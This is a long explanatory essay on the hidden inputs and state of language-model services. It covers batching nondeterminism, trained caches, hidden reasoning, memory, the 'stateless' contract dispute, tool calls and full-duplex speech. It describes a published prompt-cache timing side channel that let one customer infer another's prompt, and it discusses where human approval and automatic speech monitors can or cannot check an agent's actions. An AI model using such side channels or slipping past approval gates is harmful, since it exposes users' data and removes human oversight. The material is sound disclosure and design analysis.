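Thinking Machines Lab found that the same request can return different results because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up the additions. The user can't see how busy the server is, so the results look random. Many people had blamed processors that finish their parallel work in an unpredictable order, but the lab ruled this out because a server that gets exactly the same set of requests returns the same results.

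Reusing a cache can have the same effect. If the server adds up attention in blocks of 32 tokens, 128 tokens take four blocks when nothing is cached. If 80 of them are cached and the server handles those separately, the 80 take three blocks and the other 48 take two, so the additions are grouped differently.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions stays the same regardless of batch size or how much of the text is cached. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, an open program for serving models, while keeping cache reuse and random sampling. These results support the view that the cache is saved work, because if it carried extra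 information, fixing the order of additions would not remove the differences.

On an ordinary server, the stated inputs do not fully determine a generation, because the number of other people's requests can affect rounding. How much this matters depends on the rule for picking tokens. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.3999, and rounding swaps them. If the code picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, each token's chance changes by only 0.0002, which nobody would notice. If the code always picks the most probable token, a rule people choose to get repeatable results, the swap changes the token, and everything after it may differ as well.

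### When a fast reply reveals another user's prompt

Some providers have shared cached prompts among their customers. This does not change the replies, but the first token arrives sooner when the server has recently processed the same opening text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used response times to detect whether providers shared caches between customers. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent, and the team measured the time to the first token of the reply. They collected 250 such measurements and compared them with 250 for entirely new prompts. In September and October 2024, they found caching at 8 of 17 providers. At 7 of these, one customer's prompt made replies faster for unrelated customers. The chat models they tested from OpenAI and Anthropic showed sharing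 only within an organisation, but one OpenAI model that turns text into vectors shared its cache with everyone.

An attacker could use this to check a guess about what someone else had sent. The guess has to match the prompt from its first word, so the attack only works on largely predictable texts, such as a standard form with one unknown field near the end. After Gu and colleagues notified the providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

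If the output is only the text, the shared cache is harmless in the same way as the compiler's saved files. But if the output includes when the text arrives, another user's earlier request is an unstated input, so the unit is no longer closed. Descriptions of reactive systems normally include timing, which is one reason a service can be transformational for someone who only reads its replies and reactive for someone who also times them.

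### Caches that match no text

The case for treating a cache as saved work depends on the cache being computed from the text, but developers can also train one. Eyuboglu and colleagues do this for long documents that many people ask about, such as a company's annual report. They keep the model's weights fixed and train only the numbers in a small cache, which they call a cartridge.

The model first writes questions and answers about sections of the document. Training then runs the model on these conversations twice, once with the section in its input and once with only the cartridge. It adjusts the cartridge until the model gives nearly the same probabilities for each next token as it does with the section. On long-document benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of having the full text in the input while using 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the 1.3 GB cache for 10,000 tokens would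 shrink to about 34 MB. One cartridge was trained on a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written sources, for a model that can process only 128,000 tokens at once.

In general, no text would produce a trained cache like the cartridge. Each text produces only one cache, while training can move the stored numbers to values between those that texts produce. Someone who has only the chat's transcript can't rebuild the cartridge, and deleting it would change the replies. It is extra memory, so a closed unit has to count it as input, much like a change to the weights.

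A later paper, *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), trains separate caches over large document collections. *Cartridges++* (2026) addresses off-context derailment, a side effect in which a cartridge harms replies unrelated to its document. One remedy is to train the cartridge on general instructions as well as questions about the document.

To save memory, some servers also edit an ordinary cache by discarding the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. Qasim and colleagues tested five such methods, and the output tokens matched those from the full cache only 5% to 28% of the time. The rhyme experiments that copied an internal state from one prompt into another also used an edited state. In all these cases, the transcript no longer determines the state the model computes from.

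### Reasoning that the user can't read

Now suppose that the model in the example chat also writes a 2,000-token chain of thought before each reply. The user doesn't see it, but the next request may include it.

OpenAI lets developers choose whether the model gets reasoning from earlier turns. With the setting "current_turn", it gets reasoning only from the turn in progress, so the third request contains the same 2,100 tokens as before. With "all_turns", it also gets the reasoning from the first two turns, for a total of 2,100 + 2 × 2,000 = 6,100 tokens. By default, the GPT-5.6 models include earlier reasoning, while models before GPT-5.6 leave it out.

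For example, suppose a user asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 100 without revealing it. The model writes "73" in its reasoning and "I have one." in its reply. The user then asks whether the number is above 50. If the request includes the earlier reasoning, the model can look up the 73. If it doesn't, the chosen number isn't in the input and the model can only give an answer that sounds plausible, though the chat looks the same on the user's screen in both cases.

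A chat session can keep this reasoning even if the service doesn't store it. When a developer turns off storage, OpenAI returns the reasoning encrypted, and the client sends it back with the next request. The client then holds part of the conversation's state but can't read it. Anthropic similarly attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each thinking block, the part of a response that holds the reasoning.

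According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a thinking block works on the company's newer models only if the instructions, tool definitions and all earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote the block. If a developer changes any of them, the service either returns an error or drops the block, depending on a setting. Anthropic explains in a help article that it introduced this check to make it harder for others to copy its models' reasoning.

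Switching models can also remove reasoning from the input. If Claude Fable 5.1 writes the first reply and Claude Opus 5.5 writes the second, Opus works without the reasoning behind the first reply because it can't read Fable's reasoning blocks. If Fable then writes the third reply, it can read its own earlier reasoning again. The developer may not have chosen the switch, since some services automatically send a refused request to another model. The response lists any blocks that the service dropped.

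### Summaries and saved notes

A long chat eventually becomes too expensive to process in full, or too long for the context window. The service can then replace older parts of the history with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI lets developers set the number of tokens that triggers compaction, and its example code uses 200,000. Without chains of thought, the example chat would reach that length at its 399th message.

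OpenAI's summary is an encrypted item that carries forward important earlier state and reasoning in fewer tokens. The company describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In one of its examples, the shortened history contains a readable request for a dog petting café web page, followed by an encrypted summary.

After compaction, the user may still see the full conversation while the model works from a shorter version. The transcript then contains sentences that are no longer in the input and lacks the summary that replaced them. A model writes that summary, so compacting the same conversation again could produce a different one. A server can delete and rebuild an ordinary cache without changing anything except rounding, but deleting the only copy of a summary may lose a detail for good.

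Some chatbots also carry information from one session to another. Willison described how ChatGPT's memory worked soon after its introduction in 2024. During a conversation, the model could call a function that saved a short note, such as the user's name or a preference. The software then added these notes to the input of later conversations. Users didn't see them there but could read and change them on a separate page.

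Suppose someone mentions in a chat on Monday that they are vegetarian, and the application saves a note of it. When they ask for a dinner recipe in a new chat on Thursday, the application adds the note to the model's input as ordinary text, and the model suggests lentils. The model is still stateless and its weights haven't changed, but the probabilities of its reply depend on the note as well as the visible conversation. Thursday's session is therefore self-contained only if the note counts as part of its input.

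If a chatbot recommends a supplier because of a note from last month or reasoning from two messages earlier, the transcript shows the recommendation without its source. The person can still reject the advice, but has less information for judging it.

### How to repeat one turn

To repeat the third reply of the chat, a user has to keep more than the three messages the same. Some of the conditions below determine the probability of each possible reply, and others matter only if the user wants exactly the same words.

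| What to hold fixed | Needed for |
|---|---|
| Instructions, tool definitions, all three messages and the first two replies | the same probabilities |
| Earlier reasoning, summaries and saved notes | the same probabilities |
| The model version and any trained or edited cache | the same probabilities |
| Reasoning effort, length cap and the rule for picking tokens | the same probabilities |
| The seed, a number that determines the random picks | the same words |
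| Hardware, serving software and the order of additions | the same words |

In the third request, the user must resend the first two replies unchanged. If the model generated them again, they could differ, which would change the input.

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can control everything in the table if the serving software fixes the order of additions. A developer who uses a commercial model can save the full history, including the encrypted parts, and send it again with the same settings. They can't control how many other requests the server handles at the same time, and they may lose the earlier reasoning if they switch accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2, for example, Anthropic drops thinking blocks from an unlinked account without returning an error. A person using a chat app has the least control, because the app assembles the input and may add notes that don't appear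 in the conversation.

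## A contract that turned on the word "stateless"

In early 2026 the difference between a stateless model and a service that keeps state began to matter commercially. Microsoft had exclusive rights to host what the companies called "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI agreed to build a service with Amazon that keeps state.

### Two announcements on one day

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and its cloud business, Azure, was the exclusive host of OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets developers' programs send requests to OpenAI's software. In October 2025 the two companies loosened the arrangement so that OpenAI could develop products with other companies. Any "API products" among them would run only on Azure, while "non-API products" could run on any cloud, but the announcement didn't define either term.

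On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced that they would build a Stateful Runtime Environment for agents. It would serve as a harness and store what an agent needs between steps. Developers would use it through Bedrock, the platform where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers AI models. AWS also became the only outside cloud company that could sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run teams of agents. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of it to come later if certain conditions were met. According to GeekWire, the $35 billion commitment would lapse if the companies' collaboration agreement ended.

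OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists what the runtime carries forward from step to step: "memory/history, tool and workflow state, environment use, and identity/permission boundaries". OpenAI says stateless APIs suit simple cases with "one prompt, one answer, maybe one tool call". For anything longer, developers have to work out how to store state, call tools, handle errors and resume an interrupted task. Their own programs can therefore supply what a stateless call lacks.

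The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that "Azure remains the exclusive cloud provider of stateless OpenAI APIs". Azure would also host any stateless API calls that resulted from OpenAI's work with other companies, "including Amazon". They wrote that their October terms had not changed and that they had "always contemplated" collaborations like this one. But the October announcement separated API products from non-API products and did not use the word "stateless".

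### A threat to sue, then an amendment

Microsoft was soon considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon over the arrangement, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026). Microsoft executives reportedly believed that the plan would violate the spirit of their agreement, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times. The three companies were in talks to avoid a lawsuit.

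In TechSpot's account, OpenAI argued that Microsoft's rights covered only stateless models, and that OpenAI could build other products with third parties as long as it did not offer them primarily as APIs. Microsoft replied that nobody could in practice build a system of this kind without stateless API calls underneath. A Microsoft spokesperson publicly quoted the joint statement's sentence about Azure and called it a "legal obligation" (Carey, 2026, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*).

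Amazon also told its staff how to describe the runtime, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims*. They could say it was "powered by" OpenAI's technology, but must never say that it "enables access" to ChatGPT or "calls on" it. The approved phrase suggests a finished product with a model inside, whereas the other two suggest that customers reach the model itself, as they would through an API.

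Outside observers mostly saw the distinction between stateless and stateful uses of a model as a legal device with some technical substance. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group, quoted in Network World's *OpenAI's $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), said OpenAI was trying to exploit it as a loophole. He thought the agreement with Microsoft left some boundaries unclear, "likely by design". The newsletter article *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* said the distinction might be "clever legal engineering" but was also a sign of a real technical shift, because agent developers usually have to build the part that keeps state themselves.

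The exclusivity ended on April 27. Under the amended agreement, OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap. The word "stateless" does not appear in the announcement. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but never took legal action.

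One day later, OpenAI and AWS began a limited preview of both kinds of product. Customers could get ordinary OpenAI models through Bedrock, as well as the agent runtime, now called Bedrock Managed Agents. The runtime had reached public preview by OpenAI's update of December 1.

### One claim in six calls

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the $80 back. An agent handles the claim in six calls to a model.

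| Call | New in the input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the customer's message | a request to look up the order |
| 2 | the order record | a request for the shop's refund rules |
| 3 | the rules, under which refunds above $50 need approval | a request for an employee's approval |
| 4 | the approval, which arrives the next morning | a request to pay $80 |
| 5 | an error message from the payment system | a request to check whether the money went out |
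| 6 | confirmation that it did | a reply to the customer |

Each input also contains everything from the earlier calls. If each call takes five seconds, the model runs for a total of 30 seconds on a claim that stays open overnight.

Some program has to do the rest: keep the history, carry out the lookups, remember until morning that the claim is waiting for approval, and check that this agent is allowed to make payments. If the program lost track of the payment after call 4, it might start again and pay the customer twice. These tasks closely match OpenAI's list of what the runtime carries forward.

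The shop could write that program itself. Shortly before the amendment, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the newsletter Stratechery that customers were already doing this. They built agents from AgentCore, Amazon's set of components for memory, permissions and safe execution, and called OpenAI's model directly from there. The shop could also hand the whole claim to the runtime. The model can receive the same six inputs either way.

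If the unit is a request, processing the claim takes six stateless calls, each of which has its complete input at the start and ends with an output. If the unit is the workflow, it is a single stateful process whose input is incomplete until the employee approves the refund the next day. Both descriptions are accurate, so the same 30 seconds of computing could fall under Microsoft's exclusive right or outside it, and even an engineer who knew every detail of the system could not have said which without knowing the unit.

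### Where a court could have drawn the line

A court would have started from the words, and both sides could have found support in the joint statement. Microsoft could have pointed to the sentence about stateless calls that result from work with Amazon, and argued that there was no reason to mention such calls if a stateful product contained none. OpenAI could have answered that the sentence was about plain calls that Amazon's customers might make alongside the runtime. It could also have argued that every call to a language model is stateless if one looks only at the model, so "stateless" would exclude nothing on Microsoft's reading. Courts generally try to give each word in a contract some effect.

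The line could be drawn in several places, with different results for a runtime that makes its six calls on Amazon's servers.

| What decides | Result for the runtime |
|---|---|
| Whether the model keeps anything between calls | Azure only |
| Who stores the history | any cloud |
| Where the model runs | a breach, unless the six calls go to Azure |
| What the customer buys | any cloud, if the shop buys a service that handles claims |

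Storage of the history is the easiest of these to check. The shop's own program would count as a user of the stateless API, and the runtime would not. But OpenAI's ordinary API can also store conversations, so under this rule Microsoft would have lost exclusivity over part of the product its right was meant to cover. The rule would also be easy to get around. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* described Microsoft's right as covering queries in which developers don't share who is asking or for what purpose. If that description is taken literally, a developer could have moved a call to Amazon by attaching a customer number and a one-line purpose.

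The argument might have been unnecessary, depending on where the model ran. Bickley pointed out that if Frontier merely passed calls to a model on Azure, Microsoft would get paid for that usage. (Microsoft already received a share of OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other clouds, so it mainly stood to lose the hosting business.) Reporters at first disagreed about where the model would run. GeekWire wrote that Frontier would stay on Microsoft's infrastructure even when Amazon sold it. Axios corrected its own story to say that Frontier would run on Bedrock for customers who bought it from Amazon and on Azure for those who bought it from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights* relayed a report that the runtime would use OpenAI models entirely on AWS infrastructure. The finished product works that way, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock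 Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*.

However, the joint statement let OpenAI use computing capacity outside Azure, so running a model on another company's machines was not in itself a breach. A court would still have had to decide which products the restriction covered.

The remaining test is what the customer buys, and it comes closest to the October 2025 terms. Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the distinction was between direct API access on Azure and a managed service on Amazon, and Altman agreed that it was. The shop in the example pays for a service that handles refunds and never sends requests directly to the model. On this view "API" matters as much as "stateless", because the six calls happen inside the product, where the customer has no access to them.

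This seems the most workable of the four rules, since it gives Microsoft a meaningful right and still leaves OpenAI something to sell elsewhere. But a developer could send the runtime a single question, take the answer and close the task, which would effectively be an ordinary API call. A court would then have had to consider what the product was mainly for, as OpenAI's reported phrase "primarily offered as APIs" allows.

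OpenAI and Microsoft had needed a unit to divide up a market, and the amendment ended that division, so nobody had to settle what "stateless" meant. No court ruled on it. The joint statement was a public summary, not the contract, and the collaboration agreement between OpenAI and Amazon is also unpublished. GeekWire found the related financial filings heavily redacted. Thompson explains the amendment on commercial grounds. Many large companies wanted OpenAI's models on the cloud they already used, so exclusivity was driving customers away from OpenAI and thereby damaging Microsoft's own investment, a stake of roughly 27%.

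### Remembering and acting

VentureBeat described the choice between the two clouds as whether a company needs its AI to "think" (stateless) or to "remember and act" (stateful). This matches how the companies marketed the products, but remembering and acting are separate properties. A stateful chat service may store every message and only return text for a person to read. In the refund claim, call 4 is stateless, but it outputs a request to pay $80, and a program that carries out such requests automatically will send the money.

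The contractual distinction is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is a tool in the safety sense. In the example, a person decides whether to pay the refund because the shop's rules require approval for refunds above $50, regardless of who stores the history or which cloud runs the model. If the shop raised that limit to $100, the model could request the payment in call 3. The claim would then take five calls, all still stateless, and no employee would see it before the shop paid.

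## Input that arrives before the answer is finished: tool calls and live speech

In the refund claim, the error message in the fifth call could not have been part of the first call, because the payment system produced it in response to the fourth. With tool calls, part of the input often does not exist until the model has produced some output. Input and output overlap more in live speech, because the person can keep talking while the model answers.

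### A question about tomorrow's weather

Suppose a person asks "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" and the developer has told the model about a forecast function.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | harness | sends the model the question and a description of the function |
| 2 | model | writes a call with the function's name, "Oslo" and tomorrow's date, then stops |
| 3 | harness | runs the function and gets "rain from 14:00, 8 mm" |
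| 4 | harness | adds the call and the result to the text and sends everything to the model |
| 5 | model | writes "Yes, from about two in the afternoon." and stops |

*Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard protocol for tool calls, in which each result must come directly after its call in the history and the model writes nothing while the function runs.

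Steps 2 and 5 are separate generations. Each has its complete input when it begins, but the exchange as a whole does not. The harness can't include the forecast in step 1 because the model's output in step 2 determines whether a forecast is requested, and for which city and day.

The exchange isn't closed either. Say the model requests the forecast with probability 0.95, the service reports rain with probability 0.3, and the model then writes this particular reply with probability 0.9. The probability of the whole sequence is

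0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26

In plain generation, every factor in such a product comes from the model. Here the 0.3 comes from the weather service, so the question, the weights and the rule for picking tokens are no longer enough to determine how likely the reply is.

### Who runs the tool, and what it touches

Some providers run tools such as web search on their own servers. The caller then sends one complete request and receives one answer at the end, although the provider's harness goes through the same five steps. The exchange is still not closed, because the forecast is an input that the caller never supplied. The caller also can't inspect the tool call before it runs.

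The boundary is easier to draw when a tool only reads fixed data. If the function looks up Oslo's average October rainfall in a table that never changes, its result depends only on the call. The table can then count as part of the input, like the compiler's clock reading, which makes the exchange closed. The whole table has to count, even if the model reads only one row, because nobody knows beforehand which row it will request.

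A forecast changes several times a day, but a harness can save a copy at the start and use it to answer every call. Otherwise, a model that calls the forecast tool for Oslo at 11:59 and for Bergen at 12:01 may compare an old forecast with a new one. Aircraft control systems similarly hold sensor readings in a buffer until the next step.

Now suppose the person had added, "If it will, email Anna to bring an umbrella." The harness sends the email as soon as the model requests it, so Anna may have read it before the model writes its closing reply. The exchange has had an effect outside the text before its end, so it fails the condition that the output counts only at the end. Cancelling the rest of the generation doesn't recall the email, and rerunning the exchange to get a better reply sends a second one.

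Reading and acting are sometimes hard to separate. A web search for a patient's name and diagnosis changes no file, but it gives both to the search company. Writing to a scratch file that the harness later deletes does change a file, but it affects nobody outside.

Feng and colleagues let developers label which data each tool reads and which it writes. Two calls that only read the same calendar can run at the same time, while a call that adds an appointment has to wait for earlier calls that use the calendar. If a tool has no label, their software treats it as reading and writing everything, and runs it in order. The labels are meant to prevent calls from interfering with each other, so they are only a rough guide to which calls need permission. A search in a paid database, for example, only reads data but costs money. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, recommends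 that a gateway check every action with side effects against the organisation's policies before it runs.

### An answer, or a request and a way to continue

There is a formal way to describe the weather exchange without pretending that its input was complete. Let F be a function that takes a text x and returns one of two things:

- an answer a, or
- a request q together with a function k

Programmers call k a continuation. It takes the result of the request and returns, once more, either an answer or a request with a new continuation. For the question about Oslo:

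F(question) = request "forecast for Oslo, tomorrow", with continuation k

k("rain from 14:00, 8 mm") = answer "Yes, from about two in the afternoon."

With a stateless model, k is nothing more mysterious than the text so far. To apply it, the harness appends the result r and runs the model again:

k(r) = F(x, q, r)

(If the code picks tokens at random, F returns probabilities for the possible answers and requests.) A harness can therefore store k indefinitely, as the shop's program did overnight while it waited for an employee to approve the refund. The harness can also use k twice, so a developer could give k a second input, "dry all day", and see what the model would have replied.

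Each use of F or k has a complete input and returns a complete output, even when that output is only a request. The definition does not cover where r comes from. A developer can connect the same model to a real mail server or to a test program that always returns "sent". F is identical in both cases, but Anna receives an email only when the mail server is real.

### Calls that do not wait

Waiting for tools wastes time, so several teams have built systems in which the model keeps writing while a tool runs. In an early one, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024) surrounded the model with a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and rules for which events move the system from one state to another. The system handled speech as well as tools.

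Gim, Lee and Zhong introduced AsyncLM in *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (2024). The software inserts each function call's result into the text as soon as it arrives, wherever the model is in its output. They call this an interrupt and fine-tuned models to handle it. On tasks from a function-calling benchmark, AsyncLM finished 1.6 to 5.4 times as fast as a system that waits for each call.

An ordinary stop token is not enough in such a system. A model that stops writing may have finished or may be waiting for a result, and the harness has to distinguish the two cases.

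Timing also becomes part of the input. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second while it waits for a weather forecast. A forecast that takes two seconds arrives after 100 tokens, and one that takes three seconds arrives after 150. In that extra second, the model may have written that it can't say yet whether it will rain. A slow network can therefore change the reply even when the question and the forecast are the same.

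Feng and colleagues avoid inserting results in the middle of a generation. When the model calls a function, their software immediately returns a placeholder, such as "forecast_1", and runs the function in the background. The protocol treats the placeholder as the call's result, so the model can continue. The real value arrives between two turns, in a message that links it to the placeholder. If the model can't continue without the value, it calls another function that waits for it. This works with existing models without retraining.

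A model can also use a placeholder in a later call. It might request an email to Anna with the contents of forecast_1 before the forecast exists. The software holds the email until the forecast arrives. If the forecast fails, the software cancels the email and tells the model about the failure and the cancellation.

The most that this method can gain is

(time spent writing + time spent on tools) / (the larger of writing time and critical path)

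The critical path is the longest chain of tool calls in which each call has to wait for the one before it. Suppose the model writes for six seconds, and three tools take three, four and two seconds. If the two-second call needs the result of the four-second call, the critical path is six seconds. Doing everything in sequence would take 15 seconds and overlapping the work would take at least six, so the best possible speedup is 15 / 6 = 2.5. Feng and colleagues measured speedups of 1.26 on web search tasks and 1.40 on repairing bugs in real software, with no loss of accuracy. Such tasks leave less room for overlap when the model has to read one result before choosing the next call.

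Placeholders complicate approval because a person who approves the email when the model requests it does so before the full text is available to anyone, including the model. The harness could instead request approval after filling in the forecast and before sending the email. Feng and colleagues' software already pauses at that point, but it does so to keep the calls in the right order, not to request approval.

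### New information in the middle of a chain of thought

A person may also want to change the question while the model is still reasoning about it. Usually, they stop the generation, edit the prompt and start again. This gives the new generation a complete input but discards the reasoning so far.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when the model keeps its partial reasoning instead. They split a generation in two. With q for the question, r₁ for the reasoning before the interruption, i for the inserted text, r₂ for the remaining reasoning and a for the answer:

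M(q) → r₁

M(q, r₁, i) → r₂, a

Live speech resembles a tool call in that the model continues generating after new input arrives, but the input can arrive after any token, not only where the model generates a request. The unit that allows for this is the single forward pass, because it ends after every token.

The experiments tested openly downloadable models on mathematics and programming problems. The team first recorded a model's full reasoning on a problem, then cut it at points between 10% and 90% of its length. They used three kinds of interruption.

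Some of the interruptions were instructions to stop reasoning and answer at once. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning the model had completed. When the model was interrupted early on hard problems, its answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual because it kept reasoning in the answer itself. In programming tasks, it did this in code comments. The team calls this reasoning leakage.

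In other tests, the team told the model to hurry. This did little harm on easy problems, but on harder ones some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which the team calls panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30%.

In the third kind, the researchers altered a detail in the original question and supplied the correct version partway through the model's reasoning. In one programming problem, judges award each band a score from 0 to y, and the update changes the range to 1 to y. One model referred to the correction, then went back to the original statement and used its reasoning on the contradiction between the two. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when an update came late. When the reasoning was interrupted at the 30% point, about 80% of the errors involved this kind of doubt about whether the update was right.

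After the update, the researchers inserted a few sentences, written as if by the model, saying that the user had provided the update and that the model had verified this. The model had not verified anything, but it continued from these sentences as it would from a reply that a developer had written for it. The insertion removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the contest mathematics and programming tasks. Taking in the update usually required fewer tokens overall than starting again.

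The team could not run the test properly on closed models because their interfaces don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. Models may also have improved since. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of current coding assistants can already send new instructions while a task is running, though the companies have not disclosed how this works.

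Yakushev and colleagues run several copies of a model at once on shared memory. One copy can reason about a problem while another reads the growing chain of thought and summarises it for the user. The copies share parts of the key-value cache, so they don't need to send each other text. If two copies write at the same time while reading each other's work, they create a cache that no sequential run would produce. As with a trained cartridge, no single transcript can then represent the model's state. The team used Qwen models that had no special training to follow live video, play video games and monitor computer systems. The models could also set up such arrangements themselves, though not yet reliably.

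### Speech in frames of 80 milliseconds

A voice assistant that works in turns has to decide when the person has finished speaking, usually by waiting for silence. The software's guess therefore determines where the input ends. If someone asks "Will it rain tomorrow", pauses to think and adds "in Oslo", the software may take the pause for the end of the question.

Moshi, a speech model from the French research laboratory Kyutai, does not divide conversation into turns. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, call it the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. In telecommunications, a full-duplex line carries signals in both directions at once, as a telephone line does. Earlier systems used separate programs to recognise speech, write a reply and read it aloud, which typically took several seconds per turn. They also had no good way to handle overlapping speech, which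 accounts for 10 to 20% of spoken time.

Moshi divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 frames per second. Each frame has 17 tokens in parallel streams:

- 1 text token, for what Moshi is saying
- 8 audio tokens for Moshi's voice
- 8 audio tokens for the user's voice

In every frame, a large transformer processes the conversation so far and a smaller one produces the frame's tokens one after another. The software picks Moshi's nine tokens from the model's probabilities and turns the eight audio tokens among them into sound. The model also predicts the user's eight tokens, because it learned from recordings of both sides of a conversation. In live use, the software replaces those predictions with what the microphone recorded.

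In one minute, Moshi goes through 750 frames. The model supplies 6,750 tokens and the microphone 6,000.

Each frame still fits the formula for one step of a reactive system:

(Moshi's next frame, new history) = f(the user's latest frame, old history)

As with the lift, each step on its own is transformational. If a user says "no, Bergen" while Moshi is talking about Oslo, the words become input to the next few steps without interrupting the current one, and Moshi can change course within the same sentence.

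When Moshi isn't speaking, it keeps producing frames of near-silence and fills its text stream with padding tokens, which make up about 65% of that stream in English conversation. Silence is therefore an output like any other, and Moshi doesn't need to write a stop token at the end of a reply. The conversation ends when somebody closes the connection or when it grows too long for the model to process. In its final training, Moshi processed 3,000 frames, or four minutes, at a time.

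Moshi has to process sound as fast as it arrives. If a text model takes twice as long as usual, the reader gets the same reply later. If Moshi needed 100 milliseconds for each 80-millisecond frame, it would be 15 seconds behind after a minute and useless for conversation. Because Moshi's surroundings set its pace, it is reactive even in the narrow sense that André and colleagues reserve for systems such as autopilots. Its theoretical delay is 160 milliseconds, one frame to take in the sound and another because the model produces the finer details of its voice one frame late. In practice the delay is about 200 milliseconds, compared with an average gap of 230 milliseconds between speakers in ten human languages.

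### One model talks while another works

In July 2026 OpenAI brought full-duplex speech to ordinary users by making GPT-Live the basis of ChatGPT's voice mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the model decides "many times per second" whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" or translate while the user is still talking.

If a user asks GPT-Live something that requires a web search or long reasoning, it passes the task to a text model, initially GPT-5.5, and keeps talking. When the text model finishes, GPT-Live adds the result to the conversation. The title *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes this arrangement.

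GPT-Live's design resembles the one in the STATEMATE paper, where a reactive control part starts and stops activities that may themselves be simple transformations. In GPT-Live, the control part is a learned model instead of a diagram that an engineer drew. The background model receives a task and returns a result, possibly after making tool calls, and doesn't have to keep up with the speech.

Dividing the work between GPT-Live and a background model creates a problem that a single stream of frames doesn't have. Suppose the user asks for Oslo's forecast and, two seconds later, says "sorry, Bergen". GPT-Live receives the correction immediately, but the background model is already working on the Oslo request. Some program has to cancel that request, send a new one, or keep the Oslo forecast from being presented as Bergen's.

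Since September, developers have been able to build the voice model into their own applications and choose the background model, including one from another company. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) mentions that the model also supports turn detection for developers who want explicit turn boundaries. An application can then treat the conversation as a series of separate inputs and outputs, although the model itself has no such boundaries. In early tests by Speak, a language-lesson company, its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than with earlier turn-based systems.

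### What a person can check in time

In each of these cases, something takes effect before the exchange is over. The cases differ in how much someone can inspect before that happens.

| Case | What exists before it takes effect | Who can check it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that the caller's harness runs | the complete call | a person, with no time limit |
| Tool call that the provider runs | the complete call, on the provider's servers | the provider's software |
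| Tool call with a placeholder | the call, with some of its content missing | a person, if the harness asks again once the value has arrived |
| Live speech | the next fraction of a second of sound | software |

An ordinary tool call gives a person the best opportunity to intervene, because the model has stopped and won't write anything else until it gets a result. The email to Anna is still in the harness as a recipient and a text, so someone can read it, correct it or refuse to send it. If they refuse, the harness returns the refusal as the result and the model continues from there. Whether anyone can review the email before it is sent depends on how the developer has set up the harness.

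Speech has no comparable pause. Eighty milliseconds is shorter than a typical syllable, so a person who wanted to approve a five-second sentence would have to delay it by at least five seconds, making the conversation slower than with the old pipelines. OpenAI therefore relies on automatic checks. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes software that checks what the user and the model say as the conversation unfolds. The software can steer or interrupt a reply, play a safety message or, in more serious cases, end the conversation. By then, the user may already have heard the beginning of the sentence.

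A spoken sentence can mislead or upset someone, but it doesn't send emails or change files by itself. The voice models' limited access to tools partly separates these two kinds of effect. At launch they could not run code and had broad access to tools only through the models they delegate to, and Thurrott (2026) reported that they did not yet support connected apps. A request sent to a background model becomes an ordinary tool call, which a harness can hold for approval while the conversation continues.

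OpenAI's example code for developers illustrates this choice. It connects the voice model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to answer spoken questions about a collection of program files. One setting gives Codex read-only access, and another stops it from asking for approval. The combination is reasonable because Codex can read the files but not change them. If a developer later allowed changes but left the approval setting as it was, a spoken remark could lead Codex to edit a file without anyone seeing the edit first.

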